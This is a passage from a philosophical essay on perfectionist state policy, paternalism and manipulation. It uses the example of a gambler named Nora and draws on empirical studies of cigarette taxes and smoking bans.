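Waldron had objected that subsidising one activity is unfair to people who prefer another. Mang answers by comparing the state to a college that spends student fees on workshops about job interviews. The workshops are useless to students who plan to go on studying, but it would be odd for those students to complain if the same fees also paid for scholarships they could apply for. Likewise, a hermit may get nothing from a policy that encourages friendship, but may benefit more than most people from public libraries. Mang therefore wants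 the state to promote many goods at once, and to claim only that each is good for "most, if not all, people". He excludes religions because they contradict one another and people disagree too deeply about them.

This is a reasonable defence of a varied programme, but it depends on what the programme funds in practice. Nora may find that the state funds libraries, galleries, choirs and football pitches, but nothing she would ever use. Mang could reply that hardly anyone is indifferent to every good on a long enough list, which is probably true but doesn't show that everyone gets a fair return. He also needs judgements that nobody can reasonably doubt, and "friendship is good for most people" meets that standard more easily than the same claim about opera.

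### Changing what people's choices cost

Waldron also argues that even if prices never coerced anyone, "messing with the options that one faces" can be a form of manipulation, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He thinks people should choose between ways of living on their merits. If the state makes gambling more expensive because officials think it is a poor way to live, it gives Nora a reason to stop that has nothing to do with whether they are right. Waldron adds that this insults her by treating her as incapable of deciding the question for herself.

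He also says that taxes and subsidies distort people's understanding of what they are choosing. This is hard to believe of a tax that everyone knows about. Nora can see that the price of the machines has gone up, know why, and think as highly of them as before. Moked adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies need not exploit anybody's weaknesses either. So if taxes and subsidies are manipulative, it must be because they get people to act for the wrong reasons.

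Moked tests this idea with the example of a composer who must choose between writing concert music and advertising jingles. She may think concert music more worthwhile, but advertising agencies pay very well for jingles. The state offers grants for concert music. If money is the wrong kind of reason for her choice, the agencies' fees are as bad as the grant. The grant may even help her choose on the merits, because she could then pay her rent either way.

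Unlike the composer, who already wants to write concert music, Nora does not want to sing. Moked hopes that indifferent people will try a subsidised activity because it is cheap and then discover what is good about it. He concedes that, if acting for the wrong reasons is a serious worry, governments should set taxes and subsidies at levels that influence the eager and the indifferent but not those who firmly prefer something else.

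George Sher gives a more general reply to Waldron in *Beyond Neutrality*, where he argues that no government can avoid shaping its citizens' preferences and incentives. Planning rules affect whether a town has an arcade, and bus timetables affect who can get to choir practice. Sher concludes that if governments have these effects anyway, they do not reduce autonomy further by producing them on purpose.

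Sher is probably right about autonomy, if autonomy means how well people can choose. A bus timetable that keeps Nora from the arcade restricts her just as much whether or not the planners were thinking about gambling. But the complaint about manipulation partly concerns intentions. If someone's friends secretly agree to be busy every Friday so that she will stay in and study, she has a grievance that she wouldn't have if they just happened to be busy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that the insult Waldron describes depends on the state acting intentionally.

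Wall replies to Waldron that people choose in an "ethical environment" of options and pressures, many of which make it harder to think clearly. A state that does nothing leaves those pressures in place. Some perfectionist policies could counteract them and help people respond to the reasons for and against each option. Wall distinguishes these policies, which protect people's ability to choose, from policies that favour particular choices because those choices are better.

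The distinction matters for gambling. If bright lights and near misses keep people at the machines longer than they intended, a tax that pushes owners towards slower machines might help players act on their own judgement. The state could defend this tax without saying that gambling is a poor way to live. It could not use the same defence for a subsidy meant to turn contented gamblers into singers.

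### Quong on who loses from a subsidy

Quong makes the charge of manipulation more precise with an account he takes from Robert Nozick. On this account, as Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, someone manipulates a person if they deliberately change her situation so that she makes a choice she would not otherwise have made, and she would have preferred her original situation.

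An ordinary discount does not meet this definition, because few people mind having an extra cheap option. But Quong points out that a subsidy comes with a tax. The policy takes money that citizens could have spent as they liked and makes one officially favoured option cheaper. Quong thinks they would prefer to have kept the money, so the policy subjects their wills to the state's judgement about how to live.

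In a hypothetical town, choir membership costs £120 a year. The council subsidises it to bring the price down to £60, and half the town joins, so the council has to collect £30 from every resident to cover the subsidy. The effect on each resident depends on how much she values a year of singing.

| Value of a year's singing to the resident | What she does | Effect of the policy on her |
|---|---|---|
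| Less than £60 | Stays away, as before | Loses £30 |
| £60 to £90 | Joins because of the subsidy | Loses up to £30 |
| £90 to £120 | Joins because of the subsidy | Gains up to £30 |
| More than £120 | Joins, as she would have anyway | Gains £30 |

Only the residents in the second row meet Nozick's definition, because the policy has changed what they do and they would rather have kept their £30. Those in the third row have also changed what they do, but they prefer the new arrangement. Nora, who sees no point in singing, belongs in the top row. She loses £30 and goes on gambling, so she can complain about the tax but can't claim that the council has manipulated her.

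Billingham's own criticism is that Quong assumes people were entitled to the money before the state took it. Raz denies this, because he thinks citizens have a duty to provide one another with an adequate range of valuable options. If Nora owes £30 towards that duty, the state takes nothing she was entitled to keep when it collects the money. Billingham credits this point to Kramer, but adds that it applies only if people would lack adequate options without the state's help. If a town already has twenty choirs, Raz's duty gives the council no reason to subsidise another.

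### Whether subsidies treat adults as incompetent

Quong therefore asks why perfectionist subsidies are ever necessary. If everyone has a fair share of resources, and singing is as good as officials believe, people can pay for it themselves. Officials who still want to subsidise it must think that people will fail to see its value or lack the willpower to act on it.

Quong thinks this makes the policy paternalistic, even though it forces nobody to sing. He defines a paternalistic act as one that aims to benefit someone and is motivated by a negative judgement about her ability to advance her own good in that situation. This definition is wider than interference against someone's will, because it includes acts the person welcomes. Billingham repeats Quong's example of a woman who promises her boyfriend dinner at his favourite restaurant if he finishes a paper, because she expects him to watch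 football otherwise. Her offer is harmless by ordinary standards. But Quong thinks citizens should treat one another as equals who can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of the good, and that a state lowers their moral status when it acts on the opposite assumption.

Kramer objects that a subsidy only responds to people's inclinations, much as a shopkeeper does when she sets her prices. Billingham thinks the comparison fails because the shopkeeper is pursuing her own good, whereas the perfectionist state adjusts prices for people's good and expects them to choose worse without its help. Mang replies that the state need only assume that people do not always make the best decisions without help, which he considers a modest assumption and not an insult to anyone.

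The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar defence. When the state enforces a disputed principle of justice, it presumes that the citizens who reject the principle are mistaken, yet nobody thinks this denies their equal status. Quong replies that even people with a perfect sense of justice would need a state to coordinate them and to assure each that the others will do their part. Enforcing justice therefore does not imply that anyone is bad at judging it.

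Billingham's strongest argument follows this answer. People who judge their own interests well may still need a state to preserve a wide range of options, because that range depends on what everyone else chooses. Suppose each resident of a city goes to the opera once every few years and would be sorry to lose it. None of them can keep the opera house open by buying one more ticket, so it may close even though nobody has made a mistake, and fewer people will then learn to like opera. A subsidy could prevent this without implying that anyone is incompetent.

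Quong accepts that a few cultural goods may work like this, but thinks they are rare. Theatres, galleries and sports grounds can usually charge for entry. Kramer gives the example of a free public festival meant to create fellowship among citizens. That fellowship might disappear if people had to come as paying customers. Billingham admits that how many subsidies this argument can justify depends on the details of each case.

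Billingham also questions Quong's account of why paternalism is wrong. Someone who values autonomy as Raz does may not object to paternalism that protects people's capacity to choose. Quong replies that reasonable people disagree about the value of autonomy. But that disagreement matters only to those who already accept his view that the state must avoid controversial ideas of the good.

Another reply is that people in real societies do not have fair shares. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, argues that we should not expect a fair distribution, and that its absence makes subsidies for culture more important. This is a good reason to help people who would like to sing and cannot afford it, but it does not apply to Nora, who has the money and spends it on other things.

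### Ethical independence

Ronald Dworkin objected to perfectionist policies on different grounds in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He had already argued that each person has a special responsibility for the success of her own life, and he now derived from this responsibility a right to ethical independence. The right gives people control over fundamental matters such as religion and intimate relationships. In other matters the state may restrict freedom for many reasons, but not because it considers one disputed way of living better than another.

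This second part of the right concerns the state's reasons, so it can permit one gambling tax and forbid an identical one imposed for a different reason, as Mill's view did with taxes on alcohol. Dworkin can explain this difference more easily than Mill because he objects to the state's claim to decide how Nora should live, as well as to the burden the tax places on her.

The right does not rest on the endorsement constraint. Suppose the state subsidises the choir to change Nora's way of life, and she joins, comes to love singing and endorses it for good reasons. Her life has improved even on the constitutive view. On Dworkin's view, she may still object that the majority used its power to settle a question that was hers to decide.

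Dworkin accepts that everyone lives under the influence of other people's examples and enthusiasms. He insists that this environment must be "created organically by the decisions of millions of people", and not by political majorities who impose their decisions on everyone. Much depends on the word "organically", because the arcade's owner and his advertisers have far more influence over Nora's surroundings than most of those millions. Dworkin's defenders can say that a company, unlike a government, does not act in her name or make her pay for its campaign. That is a real difference, but it is less clear that her independence is safer when the company is the only one trying to influence her.

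Perfectionists reply that the claimed right is too broad. They agree that people should control the important decisions that shape their lives, but say this does not mean the state may never encourage anything. The reply is strongest for small subsidies, since few people would say that a council had taken control of their lives by cutting the price of a choir by £60.

### A gambling tax, a choir and an opera house

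Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, names taxes on gambling and state support for the arts among the policies at stake in this debate. Nora's case shows how hard it is to justify a gambling tax as a benefit to the person who pays it. If the rate is low, she will keep playing and have less money. A rate high enough to change her mind would have to outweigh a firm and informed preference, which Moked advises governments not to do. The better arguments for the tax concern revenue, or players whom the machines keep playing against their own judgement. Nora would then be paying to protect other people, and the state could not tell her that the tax was for her own good.

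The choir subsidy coerces nobody into singing and costs each taxpayer little. But people can easily organise and pay for a choir themselves, so the argument about preserving options seldom applies. A council could defend a reduced price for people on low incomes as a matter of fairness. If it cut the price for everyone in the hope of improving their evenings, the subsidy would be paternalistic by Quong's definition. Whether it would also be wrong depends on how much the insult matters, given that most residents would probably not notice it.

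Opera is expensive to stage and can disappear from a whole region when one company closes, so Billingham's argument fits it better. The state can also support opera for its own sake, or for other reasons unrelated to improving its citizens. Kramer thinks the state should promote excellence so that citizens can take justified pride in their society, and he compares officials who try to improve people to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to encourage her neighbours to live properly. Tahzib replies that this begs the question, because if states have a duty to help people live well, they are not meddling when they do so. Even Dworkin had argued in 1985 that a liberal state may support the arts to pass on a rich and complex culture to later generations, if it does not claim that some ways of living are better than others.

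These arguments answer the charge of paternalism, but they do not show that it is fair to make everyone pay for tickets that relatively few people use. Mang would respond by funding jazz, brass bands and football as well. Nora will never go to any of them. She cannot complain that the officials who fund the opera think her incompetent, since they may not be thinking about her at all, but she can still ask why she has to pay for it.

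## Evidence on whether people come to approve of what was forced on them, 2003 to 2026

Several arguments for and against paternalism depend on empirical claims about people. Mill thought that adults usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and Ronald Dworkin thought that threats corrupt the judgement of those who face them. Economists and psychologists have since collected evidence on both claims, though most of them did not measure whether people came to endorse what was forced on them.

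Suppose the law has required Nora to attend the choir for a year. She may turn up every week, feel more satisfied with her life, approve of the law or think singing worthwhile, and any of these can happen without the others. She might support the law because it keeps the choir going for her neighbours, and still find singing boring. Only her opinion of singing bears directly on the endorsement constraint.

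### Mistakes about means

Smoking is the most familiar case in which people seem to fail by their own standards. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan 2002) cites a finding that eight in ten American smokers wanted to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent expected to have stopped within five years, but only 31 per cent had. The heaviest smokers made the least accurate predictions. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day and expected to stop, 74 per cent were still smoking five years later, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue.

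The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a theory of government on findings like these, in articles published in 2003 and in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or making any much more expensive. For example, an employer might enrol all new staff in a pension and let them leave by filling in a form. Thaler and Sunstein want such policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so nudges are meant to correct people's mistakes about means without changing their ends. In the arcade, a machine could pause after an hour until the player pressed a button to continue. Someone who had lost track of time might go home, while Nora would press the button and keep playing.

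Nudges often change behaviour only slightly. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) pooled 126 trials run by two American government "nudge units" and found that nudges raised compliance by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly draws a stronger conclusion from the psychology. She thinks that if people regularly choose means that defeat their own ends, and many would still do so after a nudge, the state should forbid those means. She would ban cigarettes because she believes most smokers care more about a long and healthy life than about smoking. She would allow a ban only if the activity conflicts with people's own long-term ends and the ban works, does more good than harm and is the most efficient way of achieving its purpose.

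Conly's argument, like Gerald Dworkin's about insurance, might support banning the machines for the sake of other players, but it is not a reason to send Nora to the choir. Conly would also have to count Nora's lost evenings at the arcade against the ban.

### Officials' mistakes and people's true preferences

The obvious reply is that officials are as prone to error as anyone else, industries lobby them, and an official who misjudges what is good for Nora does not have to live with the result. This is Mill's distrust of the public in psychological terms. The reply is strong wherever officials would have to guess what people want, but weaker against policies such as a tobacco tax. The main failing of smokers is that they give too much weight to the next cigarette, and a legislator voting on the tax does not face that temptation. She can also read the statistics and take a year to decide.

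Research on bias also makes it harder to guess what people really want. Psychologists have found that the wording of a question, or the option people get if they do nothing, can change what they choose. If workers join a pension scheme when membership is automatic but stay out when they have to apply, it is unclear which choice reflects their real preference. Thaler and Sunstein themselves wrote in 2003 that people often lack "clear, stable, or well ordered preferences".

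One response is to ask what people would choose if they had complete information, unlimited powers of thought and perfect self-control. Thaler and Sunstein sometimes appeal to this standard, but no such person exists, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that the standard rests on too narrow an idea of human rationality. Conly's simpler answer is that most of the uncertainty is about means, and that people are fairly clear about their goals.

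Her answer works better for pensions than for food. A man may want both a long life and butter without ever having decided how many months of life he would give up for butter. If he tells his doctor that health comes first and then orders steak, the paternalist takes what he told the doctor as his true preference, but he may have said it only because people say such things to doctors. He may have no settled ranking, in which case nobody can discover one by correcting his mistakes. A cautious paternalist could appeal instead to goods that nearly everyone needs, such as health and savings, but that relies on a general view of what is good for people rather than on this man's own ends.

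Ben-Moshe describes a medical case in which the difficulty is more serious. Mr R., a man of forty-two, breaks his neck in a riding competition and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with his mind unimpaired, he asks to have the ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier he had imagined this kind of accident and told his wife he would never prefer death, whatever his condition. An intern on the case thinks that the earlier judgement expresses who he really is and that trauma has distorted the later one. She may be right, but the earlier Mr R. was only imagining paralysis, and Ben-Moshe admits that nobody can be certain which of a person's past or future judgements is authoritative.

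The behavioural evidence therefore weakens Mill's presumption most for choices that people repeatedly regret and try to undo. A smoker who has tried and failed to quit four times has shown that he wants to stop. Nora has never tried to stop, so the evidence weakens the presumption less in her case.

### Olsaretti's claim about force

Dworkin's claim about threats needs different evidence, because it concerns what force does to people's attitudes. Olsaretti (2005) gives its most careful recent version in *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*. Sen, an economist and philosopher, holds that a theory of justice should consider what people are able to do and be, not just what they achieve. Olsaretti explains why the ability matters with a hybrid theory of well-being, which requires endorsement as well as achievement. People are unlikely to endorse what they do only because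 they have no acceptable alternative, so the state will do more for their well-being by offering them good opportunities they are free to decline than by forcing them to take part.

This is a prediction about most people, so exceptions do not refute it. Olsaretti allows that people sometimes endorse what they had no choice about. Most people would still value being well fed even if somebody made them eat, and she accepts some paternalism to secure such basic needs.

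Intropi offers a psychological explanation of why force might have this effect. A flight attendant exercises three times a week because the airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without the rule she would still exercise, perhaps only twice a week, but wholeheartedly and for her own sake. The threat has given her a different reason to exercise and, on Intropi's account, has weakened or destroyed her endorsement of doing so.

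The example shows a change of motive more clearly than a change of opinion. On some days the attendant may go to the gym only because of the airline and still think that exercise is good for her. Intropi reports Simon Clarke's point that someone with libertarian convictions may resent being forced to do something and still recognise its worth. Clarke adds that the resentment can spread to the activity itself, as Olsaretti's argument requires.

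The attendant also differs from Nora in that she valued exercise before anyone threatened her. Her example concerns only how force can spoil an existing endorsement, but force can also prevent a new one from forming. Nora does not already love singing, so a paternalist could accept everything Intropi says about the attendant and still expect Nora to come to endorse singing.

### Options that have disappeared

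Olsaretti wrote about people who face a threat, and Intropi extends her claim to people who have lost an option altogether. If a state made it impossible to produce or smoke cigarettes, some people might find smoking more attractive and value their smoke-free lives less. In another example, a family locks the door during its Christmas gathering, and a relative who might have enjoyed the day comes to despise it because he cannot leave.

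Psychologists call this reaction reactance. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people want an option more when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose it. In an early test, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that after Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, women there rated them more highly than women in Tampa did, where shops still sold them. The result supports Intropi's prediction about the forbidden option. However, it does not show that the women in Miami thought less of the detergents they had to use, and liking a detergent is very different from endorsing a way of life.

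Two objections limit the extension. First, reactance depends on what people believe. If the relative never tries the door, he will enjoy Christmas as much as if it were open. Intropi replies that people usually know which freedoms they have, and that a liberal state may not deceive them about it. The reply is fair, but its second half depends on a principle about deception rather than a fact about endorsement. Second, Clarke objects that someone who has lost one bad option may still have plenty of good ones to endorse, such as chess in Nora's case.

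Intropi also points out that freedom makes endorsement easier to detect. If Nora sings when she could be at the arcade, other people have some reason to think she values singing. If the law compels her to sing, they can't tell from her attendance whether she values it, and officials would have to send her questionnaires about her attitudes. Researchers who study compulsory policies have the same problem, and most have used questionnaires.

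### Cigarette taxes and happiness

Economists have tested whether cigarette taxes make smokers better off, because two theories of smoking imply opposite answers. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumed that smokers weigh the pleasure of smoking against its later harms, including addiction, and carry out their plans. A tax only makes smoking more expensive for such people. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi instead assumed that smokers plan to stop but give in when the time comes, so a tax can help them.

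The second theory depends on how people discount the future. An ordinary planner multiplies a harm or benefit that is *k* days away by δ*ᵏ*, where δ is slightly below 1. Gruber and Kőszegi's smoker multiplies it by βδ*ᵏ*, where β is also below 1, so she gives everything after today less weight by the same extra proportion. In an invented example, δ is 1, β is 0.5, and a cigarette gives her 6 units of pleasure and does 10 units of harm to her health the next day. On Monday she plans not to smoke on Tuesday, because 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so the total becomes 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, and she smokes. A tax that lowers Tuesday's total by 2 units would make it −1, and she would keep to her plan.

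For the planner, β is 1. If he smokes, he must get more than 10 units of pleasure from it. If he gets 13, the tax merely cuts his gain from 3 to 1. Both theories predict that people will smoke less when the price goes up, so cigarette sales cannot show which is right.

Gruber and Mullainathan therefore compared changes in cigarette taxes, across American states from 1973 to 1998 and Canadian provinces from 1985 to 1998, with what people said about their happiness in large national surveys. The World Database of Happiness gives the American sample as 36,421 people and the Canadian one as 100,663. Because a tax changes who smokes, they grouped people by how likely they were to smoke rather than by whether they smoked. They predicted that likelihood from age, education, income and similar facts, then tested whether likely smokers became happier relative to other people when the tax rose.

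Each extra cent of cigarette tax lowered the proportion of predicted smokers who called themselves unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada, relative to predicted non-smokers. Taxes on beer and petrol had no comparable effect, which is evidence against the idea that smokers were happier because of what the government bought with the money. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because it implies that a 50-cent tax would reduce an American smoker's unhappiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest.

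Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, found a similar but modest benefit in Britain. They followed the same people from 1991 to 2008 and used each person's smoking history to identify likely smokers. When tobacco taxes rose, likely smokers' psychological well-being improved relative to other people's. The ban on smoking in public places, which took effect at different times in different parts of the United Kingdom, brought no such improvement.

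Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They used 629,930 interviews from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 4. According to their model, a 50 per cent rise in cigarette prices lowers the satisfaction of someone certain to smoke by 0.09 points. Smoking bans had no clear effect on average. But among the people most likely to have tried and failed to quit in the past year, a ban raised satisfaction by 0.09 points. This estimate fell to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for separate trends in each group.

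The studies may disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Gruber and Mullainathan asked whether likely smokers did better than non-smokers, while Odermatt and Stutzer asked whether they did better than before, which matters more to a smoker. Odermatt and Stutzer note that, in an earlier version of the British study, non-smokers' well-being fell as taxes rose, so smokers may have done better relative to non-smokers without becoming any happier. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the European results still did not match the American ones when Odermatt and Stutzer imitated the earlier method. Their guess is that smoking may carry more stigma in North America, which would make giving it up more rewarding.

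Their result for bans fits a third theory, in which seeing other people smoke triggers a craving so strong that no realistic price would make smokers resist it. A smoke-free pub removes that trigger, while a tax only makes it more expensive to give in.

All three studies measured satisfaction or happiness, which matters more to a hedonist than to Dworkin, and people can feel better without having changed their minds. The smokers who are supposed to benefit also already wanted to stop. Like Hurka's philosopher in front of the television, they endorsed the better activity before anyone made them do it. If taxes or bans help them, that is good evidence for correcting mistakes about means, but it doesn't show that people come to value what they had rejected.

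### Smokers before and after a ban

Surveys of smoking bans come closer to measuring a change of mind. France banned smoking in workplaces in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, Fong, Craig and colleagues (2013) interviewed 1,735 smokers and 525 non-smokers just before the first ban. They re-interviewed the group in 2008 and 2012 and recruited replacements for those who dropped out.

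| Smokers in France | Before the bans | 2012 | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw people smoking indoors on their last visit to a bar | 97% | 6% | Compliance |
| Supported the ban in restaurants | 53% | 88% | Approval of the policy |
| Supported the ban in bars | 29% | 77% | Approval of the policy |
| Had a smoke-free home | 23% | 37% | Conduct where the law did not apply |

Support for the ban in bars had already reached 61 per cent by the autumn of 2008. Such a fast change suggests that living under the law contributed to it, but Fong and colleagues had no comparison group without a ban, and the government had run publicity campaigns before each stage. The later figures for smokers include some people who had since quit, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of people still smoking.

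*Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* reports a smaller rise in support among employees in the city, most of whom already favoured a ban. Before a new smoking law, 76 per cent of 1,907 employees supported a total ban in workplaces, and afterwards 87 per cent of 1,832 did. Support rose from 59 to 81 per cent in hotels but hardly changed in hospitals, where nine in ten already agreed.

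These results are evidence against the view that people always go on resenting a restriction, but they are weaker evidence about endorsement. The French law was meant largely to protect bar staff and other customers from smoke, so a smoker could come to support it for their sake without thinking any better of life without cigarettes. He might also have decided that he liked the ban because he couldn't avoid it, as Elster's fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

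The last row of the table is more interesting because nobody was forcing these people to keep smoke out of their homes. By Intropi's reasoning, that freedom makes their conduct at home better evidence of what they value than their conduct in bars. Even so, what they seem to have endorsed is smoking outside, and some of them may have done it for their children.

The French figures therefore should not be used in the wager on Nora, which needed only a little more than a 3 per cent chance of success. The 48-percentage-point rise in support for the ban in bars shows how many more smokers approved of a rule, whereas the wager depends on the proportion of reluctant singers who learn to love singing. A better test would be to compel some people to take up an activity, leave a similar group alone, then lift the order and see who carried on and why.

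### Control and resistance

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of control from everything else that changes when a law comes in. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one participant, the agent, chooses how much to do for another, the principal. Before the agent chooses, the principal may impose a minimum. If agents were purely selfish, they would do as little as the rules allowed, so a minimum could only help the principal. Instead, most agents did less when the principal imposed one. Most of those who did less said that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

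The effect has not proved reliable. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated part of the experiment three times with 364 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the original results, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small. Kessler and Leider reported in 2012 that a minimum often did no damage when both parties had agreed to it. That finding would fit Gerald Dworkin's defence of paternalism, which he based on what people would consent to in advance.

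These experiments measured performance, and the agents worked for someone else's benefit. They make it plausible that Nora would sing worse under orders than as a volunteer, but they are little evidence of what she would think of singing after three years.

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, published in January 2026, reports a survey that asked more directly about the behaviour itself. A representative sample of 3,306 Germans said how they felt about adopting various habits voluntarily and under state enforcement. Most agreed to them as voluntary measures, but many agreed less under enforcement, objecting that it would restrict their freedom. This was true even of people who would have chosen a green way of life for themselves, much as Intropi's flight attendant would have chosen to exercise. A minority became more willing when everybody had to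 take part. People resisted climate rules more than vaccination mandates and other Covid measures.

The economist Sam Bowles, one of the researchers, told Mother Jones (2026) that mandates can sometimes get people "over a hump and tipping point", but that they also have drawbacks. The survey is the best evidence here for Olsaretti's claim, because it compares attitudes to the same conduct with and without force. It has two weaknesses as a test of paternalism. Climate rules exist mainly for other people's benefit, and the Germans were largely predicting how they would react to rules that did not yet exist. French smokers had also disliked the idea of a ban in bars, but most supported it within a year of it taking effect.

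## Which objections apply to any agent who manipulates values

Liberals wrote most of their objections to paternalism with lawmakers in mind. Suppose that Nora's sister Ruth, who has known her for forty years, decides to get her out of the arcade without telling her. Ruth plays choral music whenever she gives Nora a lift, asks friends to talk fondly about their choirs when Nora can hear them, and phones her with some small worry on most evenings when she is at the machines. After a year Nora finds the machines dull and joins a choir, and she never learns why her tastes changed. Ruth has not threatened her, closed the arcade or spent any public money. Suppose too that Ruth is right that singing gives Nora better evenings.

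The endorsement constraint does not rule out Ruth's plan. In the wager on compulsion, Nora's evenings over twenty-three years were worth 23 if everyone left her alone, and 120 if three years of forced singing won her over. Ruth's plan gives her one more year of gambling, worth 1, and twenty-two years of willing singing, worth 6 each, for a total of 133. That is better than even successful compulsion, because Nora never spends a year on something she thinks worthless.

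The constitutive view alone therefore gives no reason to object to what Ruth has done for Nora. To deny that Nora is better off, liberals have to add a condition on how endorsement arises. Ronald Dworkin's rule against methods that weaken critical thinking does not obviously exclude Ruth's method, since Nora reasons as well as she ever did. A stricter condition might exclude it, but liberals would first have to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

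### What makes an influence manipulative

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Philosophers disagree about what this perversion consists of.

Most manipulation leaves people thinking, so it doesn't fit the common idea that manipulators bypass the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would fit if it worked as people imagine, because viewers would want the advertised drink without having thought about it. But in an example of Anne Barnhill's, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She has deliberated, and her guilt was one of the things she weighed. A looser definition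 that counted every non-rational influence as bypassing reason would cover the father, but it would also cover anyone who wears a good suit to an interview.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online platforms, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. Ruth's campaign fits this definition well. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies with the invented case of Zaire, an expert in targeted marketing who has not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how and why they reached her, tries to ignore them, and still begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also objects that, if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target saw through it. Whether Ruth was manipulating Nora would then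 depend on how alert Nora was. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum cannot reply that an attempt to hide the influence is enough, because they insist that the attempt must succeed.

Robert Noggle looks at the manipulator's intentions instead. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous though his wife is faithful. Noggle defines the ideal as whatever the influencer believes it to be, partly because lying also depends on what the speaker believes, and partly because this standard lets people tell whether they are manipulating someone.

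Noggle's hard case is the sincere bigot. On his account, a racist who stirs up racial fear that he himself considers reasonable is not manipulating anybody, although he may be doing something worse. Noggle accepts this, and says the same of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements. This is awkward for anyone worried about changes in values, because the more completely a sincere person changes someone's values, the less she counts as manipulating them. Suppose Ruth merely conditioned Nora to crave choir practice while Nora still judged it pointless. Ruth would be manipulating her, because the desire would not match Nora's judgement. If Ruth also changed Nora's judgement to what Ruth sincerely thinks is the truth, it would no longer be manipulation.

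For Klenk, whether someone manipulates depends on why she chose her method. She manipulates when she tries to get another person to do, think or feel something and does not care whether her method reveals any reasons there may be for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. If Ruth chose the recordings so that Nora could hear what is good about choral singing, they were not manipulative. The telephone calls were manipulative, since Ruth chose them only because they would spoil the machines.

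Klenk's account counts some ordinary parenting as manipulation. A father who gets his small child to put on her coat by pretending it is a race cares about her reasons for wearing it, but not about showing them to her, so he manipulates her. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral term and thinks much manipulation is permissible. So if liberals use his account to show that Ruth manipulated Nora, they must still show that she did something wrong.

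*Defining Manipulation*, the first chapter of Cass Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025), offers no single definition but suggests that manipulators fail to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Sunstein had earlier said that they fail to engage this capacity sufficiently. Klenk objected that many innocent influences do not engage it at all, such as cheering up a friend with a joke. The newer wording avoids this objection only because it does not specify what respect requires.

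Sunstein also wants a legal right not to be manipulated, and thinks a rough definition is enough for that. His summary of the book, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, gives examples such as important terms buried in fine print, and subscriptions that take a moment to start and hours to cancel. Unlike Nora, people subjected to these practices lose time and money by their own standards, so a law against the practices would not have to settle which values are worth having.

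Shlomo Cohen, who also published a book on the subject in 2025, thinks that manipulation cannot be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions and is not even typically bad. Noggle now defines it as influence that works by getting people to make mistakes, including giving in against their better judgement. De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* introduces a debate between Cohen and Noggle for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. Replies from other philosophers are planned for March 2027.

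Accounts that define manipulation by the manipulator's attitude cannot supply the missing condition on endorsement. Suppose a second Ruth thinks choirs are a waste of time and only wants the house to herself in the evenings. If she did everything the first Ruth did, Nora would end up in the same state of mind. Noggle could call only the second Ruth's use of the recordings manipulative, but it is hard to see how this difference could make Nora's singing worth less to her. Klenk acknowledges that he has defined manipulative action and not what it is to be manipulated.

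Massimo Renzo's account is more useful because it also describes what happens to the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a manipulator intentionally gets people to fall short in responding to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. A liberal could therefore say that endorsement is defective to the extent that it rests on the wrong reasons. Nora's endorsement would then be sound, whatever Ruth intended, if she sings because the recordings taught her to hear how the parts fit together, but defective if she sings mainly because the machines now make her anxious.

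### The liberal objections without a threat or a state

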